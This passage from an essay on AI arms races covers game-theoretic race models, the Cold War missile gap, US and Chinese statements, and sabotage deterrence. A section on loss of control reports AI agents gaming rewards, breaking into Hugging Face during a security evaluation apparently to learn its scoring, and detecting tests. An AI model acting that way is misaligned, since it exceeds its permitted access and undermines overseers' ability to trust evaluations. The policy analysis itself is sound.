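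### The security dilemma

This is an example of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the standard account. A classic case is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain imported much of its food and needed a strong navy to protect its shipping. Germany had a growing overseas trade and began to build a large battle fleet in 1898. It hoped the fleet would make Britain respect it more, but the British saw a threat to their survival and built more and better battleships. Germany did the same, and after years of heavy spending neither country was safer.

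According to Jervis, the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Even a peaceful state then has to assume the worst about the others. When defending is easier and other states can recognise defensive preparations, a state can protect itself without alarming them.

Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines or missiles. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would stand out more, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the civilian economy. Their argument is less convincing in late 2026, when the companies closest to such a system also sell AI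 to the public.

Whether AI favours attack is disputed, and Fearon guesses that it will favour defence once both sides have it. But a decisive strategic advantage would favour attack to an extreme degree, since whoever got it first could disarm everyone else. A government that believes such an advantage is possible will find it hard to see a rival's AI programme as harmless.

### Two ways to model a race

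Students who understand the argument that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence often ask "Why are we still building this?", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher. A common answer is that the builders are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

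In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side likes joint restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. The two games call for different policies because proof that a rival is holding back gives a state a reason to stop in a trust dilemma, but a reason to race in a prisoner's dilemma, where it can now get ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* starts with the payoffs as the racer sees them and then revises them. At first, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then lowers the payoff when both race to 1, because a race makes disasters more likely, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead might not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, it raises the payoff when both hold back to 5, because countries that cooperate could also work together on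 safety. These changes turn the game into a trust dilemma.

The last step matters most, because a payoff of 5 for joint restraint would make the game a trust dilemma even if racing alone were still worth 4. So a racer who thinks that cooperation would achieve little can accept everything the paper says about danger and still see a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the paper's numbers is meant to be reliable, but a state that is unsure about its rival also needs their sizes to decide what to do.

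### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. This is a trust dilemma. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. A state then gets 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p by racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing if 3p ≥ 1 + p, so p must be at least 50 percent.

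Now suppose that a state left behind has to submit, an outcome it values at −10 instead of 0. The expected value of restraint is 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10, and that of racing is still 1 + p. The state should hold back only if p is at least 11/12, or about 92 percent. If joint racing also risks submission, because one side will lose, it might be worth −4 instead of 1. The expected value of racing is then 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4, and the threshold for holding back falls to 6/7, or about 86 percent.

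| | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Joint racing | Restraint while the other races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No submission | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A state left behind submits | 3 | 2 | 1 | −10 | 92% |
| Joint racing also risks submission | 3 | 2 | −4 | −10 | 86% |

A state can make two mistakes in this game. It can trust a rival that then races, which in the second row leaves it with −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11. Or it can race against a rival that would have held back, which leaves it with 2 instead of 3, a loss of only 1. The required confidence is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of the two losses, here 11 ÷ 12, or about 92 percent. The fear of submission makes the loss from misplaced trust look much larger, so two states that both prefer restraint may race because each is only 80 percent sure of the other.

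All these numbers are invented. The game also assumes that the two states have the same payoffs, choose once and simultaneously, can choose only racing or restraint, and cannot influence each other. The second row assumes that a state left behind is certain to submit, which is doubtful for a nuclear power. But even a 30 percent chance of submission would lower the payoff of being left behind to −3 and raise the required confidence to 80 percent.

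The result is just as sensitive to the value of joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for joint restraint and keep the other numbers the same as in the first row. A state then needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back, or 58 percent sure if being left behind means submission.

### If somebody will build it anyway

Restraint in this game means that nobody builds the dangerous technology. It could also mean building it more carefully, as in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls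 to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

A country that accelerates while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 20 percent and c is 30. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is less than 30, so two careful countries have no reason to speed up. Abraham and colleagues assume that coming second still has some value. But if coming second means submission and B is −20, the gain is 0.3 × 120 = 36, which is more than 30, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

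Here the fear of submission raises the level of trust that restraint requires and also gives each country a reason to race. Because somebody always builds AGI, each of two careful countries still has a 50 percent chance of coming second and having to submit, and it can lower that chance by accelerating. An agreement to go slowly would therefore be much more stable if it also settled what the winner may do to the loser, or if neither side built the technology at all.

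In another version, the race lasts many rounds and the countries also earn money from ordinary AI along the way. Careful development can be worthwhile if it earns more in each round than accelerating alone would. With the numbers above, it has to earn about 0.7 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to keep up once both sides think AGI is close.

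*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, reaches a gloomier result. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each is likely to sabotage the other. The competition becomes more dangerous if an AGI breakthrough brings "wonder weapons" or if a preemptive strike is possible. It also becomes more dangerous if the countries play repeatedly, which is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating.

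Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The two RAND models lead to the same conclusion. A danger that both governments recognise can make restraint stable, but a government that doubts the danger will race.

### Trading safety for speed

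*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race causes disasters. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

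A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that expects to submit to the winner has an e close to 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it would already win one time in n, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

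The table applies the model's formulas to a case where µ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Greater enmity always makes a disaster more likely unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to win. For example, when µ (the importance of capability relative to cutting corners) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

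The least expected result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous, though when enmity is low it can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own. This finding is awkward for governments, which closely follow the gap between American and Chinese models and would need to share information to build trust.

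Abraham and colleagues point out that the model assumes everyone wants to race. The model also leaves out war, theft and agreements, and assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It shows how a team can choose a risk it dislikes because it dislikes losing even more, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this, the leader in a race to build it would have to overcome three barriers before it could benefit from winning.

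The leader in a race would first have to avoid a war. A rival that knows what it is about to lose has a reason to attack the leader's project before it is finished. If the rival didn't understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race against it. Hiding the project would take better secrecy than the Manhattan Project had. The rival might also hold back because it still expects to win, but then it must be close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

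The leader would then have to keep control of the AI system it built, so that people could still restrain or correct it if it acted in ways they did not intend. If the system could defeat every foreign army, it could presumably defeat its owner's army too. A decisive advantage also probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Control methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on the next, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

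Finally, a country that won the race to avoid foreign coercion could still be coerced by a few of its own citizens. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Speed and secrecy would also leave parliament and the public little say in how the system worked.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add a simpler danger, that the state may lose. They count defeat, war and loss of control as the three risks of a race. They are less sure that a rival would attack, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they see other ways a race could lead to war. Automating armies leaves less time for decisions in a crisis,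 and secret cyberattacks could lead both sides to believe they would win. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in fighting.

Rendall and colleagues base their case for taking loss of control seriously partly on how current systems behave. Developers train AI by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Their paper cites investigations of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. Newer systems can also often detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. None of this shows that a superintelligence would escape control, and experts disagree widely about how likely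 that is.

A state that races must clear every barrier to get what it wants. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of coming first, a 90 percent chance of avoiding war, an 80 percent chance of keeping control, and an 80 percent chance of keeping its political system. Its chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 35 percent. This alone does not make racing a mistake, because restraint can fail too.

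Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a self-interested state would accept the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence, and the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. It therefore builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if China's project were equally risky, holding back would reduce the chance that humanity loses control from 10 percent to 2 percent.

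The worked game can include this danger if, in the third row of its table, a race by one or both states lowers each state's payoff by 4 points to reflect the expected damage from loss of control. Racing alone then yields −2, joint racing −8, and restraint while the other races −14. The confidence required for restraint falls from 86 percent to 55 percent, because a state now loses more by racing needlessly. But a state that is sure its rival will race should still race, since −8 is better than −14.

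That changes only if the race becomes more dangerous when the state joins it. If joint racing is 4 points worse than a race with one runner, it has a value of −12, and the required confidence is 29 percent. If it is more than 6 points worse, restraint is best even against a rival that is certain to race, because submission is then less bad than what the state risks by joining.

A government might never accept that conclusion. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who warn that thinking similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

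### What the racer can reply

A racer can answer that nobody can verify restraint, since a rival could train a dangerous system in secret. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman reply that imperfect verification is enough if it raises each side's confidence in the other's restraint above the required level.

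Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that its rival will keep an agreement, and inspectors would find a secret project 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government's confidence should rise to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92 percent, which is just enough even in the second row of the table. If its confidence starts at 50 percent, the same result raises it to 83 percent, too low for either row with submission. So imperfect inspection can help two states that already trust each other somewhat, but it may not be enough for bitter enemies.

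The racer may also argue that the rival will not stop, whatever anyone else does. If that is certain, racing is the best response in every row of the table. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on this case because it considers such certainty unrealistic. The paper argues that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and so may create the danger it feared. Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed.

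This argument can change which choice is better. If the rival in the third row has a 60 percent chance of holding back when the state does, but only a 10 percent chance when the state races, restraint yields 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2 on average and racing yields 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.4. Restraint is better, although 60 percent is far below the 86 percent the state would need if it had no influence on the rival. But if the rival would still hold back half the time when the state raced, racing would yield −1 and be the better choice. The better choice therefore depends largely on how closely each government watches the other and how far it controls its own companies, which may race for profit anyway.

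The most attractive argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could slow down near the end and use part of its lead to make the system safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, it takes full precautions if enmity is 0.5, but its AI is only 50 percent safe if enmity is 1. However, the lead in the model comes from being more capable, and a state that got ahead by neglecting safety would have more safety work to catch up on.

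A race also shortens the time for safety work before anyone can use a lead. Suppose dangerous systems are four years away without a race and two years away with one. A leader that is six months ahead and spends its whole lead on safety then has 30 months to prepare instead of 48. Racers can answer that the last months are worth more than the early ones, because researchers can then study more powerful systems and use them as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this could help, but notes that if AI improves twice as fast, each generation of assistants has half as long to work on safety before a more capable and more dangerous generation replaces it.

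Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States reaches superintelligence without provoking a war and then cares enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Any government that had raced because it feared submission would find it difficult to let its lead shrink.

Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds, arguing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her chapter to support the idea that AGI might reduce wars caused by misperception and miscalculation. AGI could also help monitor arms agreements. But these benefits come only once the systems are capable and trustworthy, so states would have to get through the most dangerous part of the race without them.

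## How the fear is voiced and how well it has matched the facts

A government decides whether to race based on what it believes about its rival, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose state A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that state B would hold back if A did, decides that this is not enough, and starts to build. B sees this and builds too. A peaceful B and an aggressive B would both have responded this way, so A has learned nothing about which one it faces. A can therefore start a race because of a mistaken belief and not discover the mistake, because B's buildup looks like proof that B was always going to race.

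### The missile gap

The best-documented mistake of this kind is the "missile gap". Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour.

The alarm began with a real Soviet lead. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and in October used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States did not fly an intercontinental missile over its full range until late 1958. In November 1957 a committee of experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither report that by 1959 American bombers might be almost defenceless against a Soviet missile attack. American intelligence agencies then tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

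| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 | mid-1958 to mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100, rising to 500 | 1960, then 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | already in place |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union probably had about four missiles ready to fire in 1961.

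The early estimates were so far off because analysts had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union. U-2 spy planes had found few launch sites but had not photographed large areas, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Analysts therefore worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that the government would want that many. The first Soviet missile was huge, slow to prepare and expensive to base, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, built only a few and waited for a better design. He hid this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American satellites began photographing the country in August 1960, and a year later analysts could see how few launch sites there were.

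By then the gap favoured the United States. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the country had dozens of intercontinental missiles, 96 missiles on submarines and about 600 heavy bombers. President Kennedy expanded the missile programmes anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then President Johnson, said that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also said that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the false alarm had helped to create the gap that people had feared.

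Several politicians and the US Air Force gained from the alarm. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Senator Stuart Symington, who publicised some of the most frightening figures, got information from a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, which made the Atlas missile. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 campaign. Khrushchev also gained while his bluff lasted, because he could press the West over Berlin despite having few of the missiles.

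Most of the Americans who raised the alarm probably believed it, and their fear was not foolish, because in 1958 nobody could rule out a large Soviet force and ignoring a real one could have been disastrous. Some of what the United States built, especially the missile submarines, also made its deterrent harder to destroy, which was worth doing whatever the Soviets did.

### A lag that was real

Stalin's fear of the American atomic bomb, by contrast, rested on a real gap. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to him that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which suggested that the work had become secret. Soviet spies confirmed that it had. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme, which produced a bomb in 1949. The United States never used its monopoly to dictate terms, though Stalin had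 feared it would.

American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came, and then expected hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Two cases cannot show whether underestimates or overestimates are more common, but the kind of evidence differed between them. In 1945 everyone could see two destroyed cities, whereas the missile forecasts depended on guesses about what a secretive government would build. For AI there is some evidence of each kind, since anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish, but outsiders have to guess at unpublished models, military uses and the government's intentions.

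### What American leaders say

The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of November 2025 lists AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the things that "will decide the future of military power" (quoted by CSIS). But it treats China mainly as an economic challenge, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026) express disappointment at this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 refers to "the AI arms race" as an established fact in a sentence about replacing parts of computer systems. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) objects that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is ahead, so the figures come from people who profit from them. This objection is fair for unreleased models but too strong for published ones, which independent groups test.

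In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The heads of several leading AI companies had backed a coordinated slowdown the day before. Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. He also wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that China would gain most from a slowdown.

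Trump did not explain what winning would involve. He was also defending an unpopular policy shortly before the midterm elections. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community. His policy has been less one-sided than his words. When Xi visited later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

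### Amodei and Brose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had started the argument about a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed him what a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might do. He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that democracies finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

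Amodei shares the fear of falling behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects with a lead would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Under this limit, American companies acting alone could gain less than a year for safety research, because China's published models are only about four to nine months behind. The companies could gain more if their unreleased models are much further ahead. Amodei hopes that a slowdown could gain "an extra year or two", but to gain two years, the companies would need either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which is one reason he supports strict export controls on chips. However, Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models, so a slowdown by American companies might slow them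 as well.

Bauschard complains that Amodei never shows how a lead in models would become military domination. Drones need factories, minerals, engineers and trained units as well as models. This is a fair objection to treating a test score as a measure of power, but it is less reassuring about China, which already has far more industrial robots than the United States. If China also led in models, it would have many of the other things it needed.

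Amodei has commercial interests in this debate. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown might preserve its lead, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. However, Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic too, and the company accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for speed limits on AI that improves itself but still rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

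*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose's view that AI can improve so fast that "if you've fallen behind, it's impossible for you to ever catch up." Brose is president of Anduril, a company that sells AI-based weapons, as the Hoover Institution notes. He bases his view on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could have caught up in missiles by building more of them.

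That loop prevents a follower from catching up only if the follower gains much less from it than the leader does, for instance because it lacks chips, and cannot copy the leader. By this reasoning, China has more to fear than the United States, which has about five times China's AI computing power. If a Chinese company took the lead tomorrow, American companies would have a good chance of regaining it. Brose's company would gain from higher spending on autonomous weapons. His claim could still be right, but like the Air Force's estimates in 1960, it needs checking by people who do not stand to gain.

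None of these leaders explicitly says that the United States would have to take orders from Beijing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* comes closest. It warns that Chinese dominance would end American "sovereignty" but does not explain how a country with thousands of nuclear weapons would lose it.

### What China seems to be racing for

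China's published plans focus more on using AI widely than on reaching AGI first. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. It adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

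A country can also compete by adopting AI widely. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, McDonald and Burrows think, much as Ding does, that deploying AI at scale matters more than having the most powerful model.

Some Chinese statements suggest an interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. The state does not necessarily share these goals, though it could adopt them quickly.

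Chinese spending looks too low for an all-out race. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, and the government launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. By CSIS's figures, Amazon invested $100 billion in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion. But Chinese companies cannot buy all the advanced chips they want, so their lower spending may reflect a shortage rather than modest aims.

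Beijing's decision to steer its companies away from Nvidia's H200 chips is probably better evidence of what it expects. A government that expected a decisive contest within a year or two would hardly turn down good chips, although one that expected a long race might do so to build its own industry. Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, though outsiders would not see a well-hidden programme.

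Scholars disagree about how to interpret China's calls for cooperation. On 19 May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said the two AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. According to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), Bessent believes China is willing to talk only because the United States is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while the United States obeys it. A country that is behind gains from limits on the leader, so China's calls are consistent with this suspicion, but they are equally consistent with a sincere wish for safety. Only an agreement with inspections could begin to show which explanation is right.

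### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, thinks talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence is itself dangerous. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If Americans race because of this story, China may feel it has to race too, which would make the story true. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of the people promoting the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

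There is good evidence that companies promoted the story. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also describes how the investor Marc Andreessen used the danger of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation. Officials were already receptive. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

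Dodge and Hochberg in effect reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, though they do not discuss him. They argue that the United States and China compete because they want different world orders, and that AI is a means to that end, so changing how people talk about AI would not settle, for example, the dispute over Taiwan. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips and other technology. Hochberg has founded several chip companies, so he too has some stake in the subject.

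Both arguments can be partly right. The United States and the Soviet Union would have been rivals without the missile gap, but by McNamara's account the United States would have built fewer missiles. Similarly, China and the United States would probably compete over AI regardless of what anyone said, but the belief that one side could win decisively could affect how fast they go and how much risk they accept.

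So far, race rhetoric seems to have had more effect in Washington than in Beijing. Two years after the commission's proposal, Rendall and colleagues still find no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. American export controls have had a more visible effect, because they gave China a strong reason to develop its own chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this effort to slow China down could itself lead to conflict. Chinese leaders also had their own reasons to fear backwardness, dating back to the Opium Wars.

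### Whether people would slow down alone

Politicians often say that the public would never accept falling behind, but the survey evidence is only indirect. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies, without mentioning a rival. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

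In the same survey, which Gallup ran with a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, nearly 80 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many must have wanted both safety rules and a lead. Gallup did not ask which they would give up if they could not have both.

Experts are more divided. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower speed, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so their answers don't measure support for slowing down while a rival carries on. The survey also took place well before AI began to speed up its own development.

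*Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers have since signed a statement in favour of a slowdown. The signatories are not a random sample of AI researchers. They endorsed a coordinated slowdown, so some of them might want the United States to keep going if China refused to join.

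## What a state that is behind can do besides racing

Even if two governments both want to slow down, each has to worry about what the other will do if it ends up ahead. The leader can promise to treat the other well, but there may be nothing to hold it to that promise once it is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell gave it a more general form in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A commitment problem can lead a declining state to attack early, even though peace would be better for both sides.

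### Why a declining state might attack

Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 a year for eleven years. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good, and the damage lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. A is getting stronger, so B's chance of winning a war is 40 percent this year but only 10 percent from next year on.

If B attacks now, it gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year on average, or 3.3 over the eleven years. If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole prize in the first year. From then on, A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting, so it will never leave B more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (10 × 0.2) = 3.0 to B, which is less than 3.3, so B attacks.

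The war makes both of them worse off. If they agreed that B would get 0.4 every year, B would receive 4.4 instead of 3.3, and A would receive 6.6 instead of 5.5. A would agree to this in the first year. But B knows that A will want to break the agreement in the second year, when fighting would get A 0.8 a year instead of 0.6.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If B's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a year, it would still end up at 10 percent. But a war in the second year would be worth 10 × (0.37 − 0.1) = 2.7 to B, so A would have to give B only 0.6 in the first year to make waiting worthwhile, and less in each later year. B would not have to trust A, because B could still punish A for withholding a concession when it was due.

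Even when the change is sudden, a small difference can make peace possible:

| Change to the example | What might cause it | War now, for B | Best possible peace, for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| war costs each side 0.12 a year | more destructive weapons | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| B's chance of winning now is 35% | A protects itself better | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| B's chance of winning later is 15% | B keeps some means of resisting | 3.3 | 3.5 |
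| A always leaves B 0.24 a year | A accepts limits it cannot undo | 3.3 | 3.4 |

In the case of AI, B is a state that expects the leader's next systems to leave it nearly defenceless. AI might also make the prize much larger, which in the example makes war more tempting even though there would be more to share. If the prize doubles from the second year on, attacking now is worth 7.3 to B and peace at most 4.0, because peace means giving up the chance to win the larger prize. The larger prize would matter less to a government that cares more about survival than riches, since a small but secure share might satisfy it.

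Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack. If war makes each side lose 0.4 a year, B gains nothing by attacking, and both sides would lose far more in a nuclear war. A nuclear power would therefore have a reason to attack only if it expected the fighting to stay limited or believed that it would lose everything anyway.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

A trailing state might try to stop the leader from getting stronger without fighting a full-scale war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this idea, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs at first and by attacking its data centres if that fails. Expecting this should deter a state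 from trying. The paper argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this situation.

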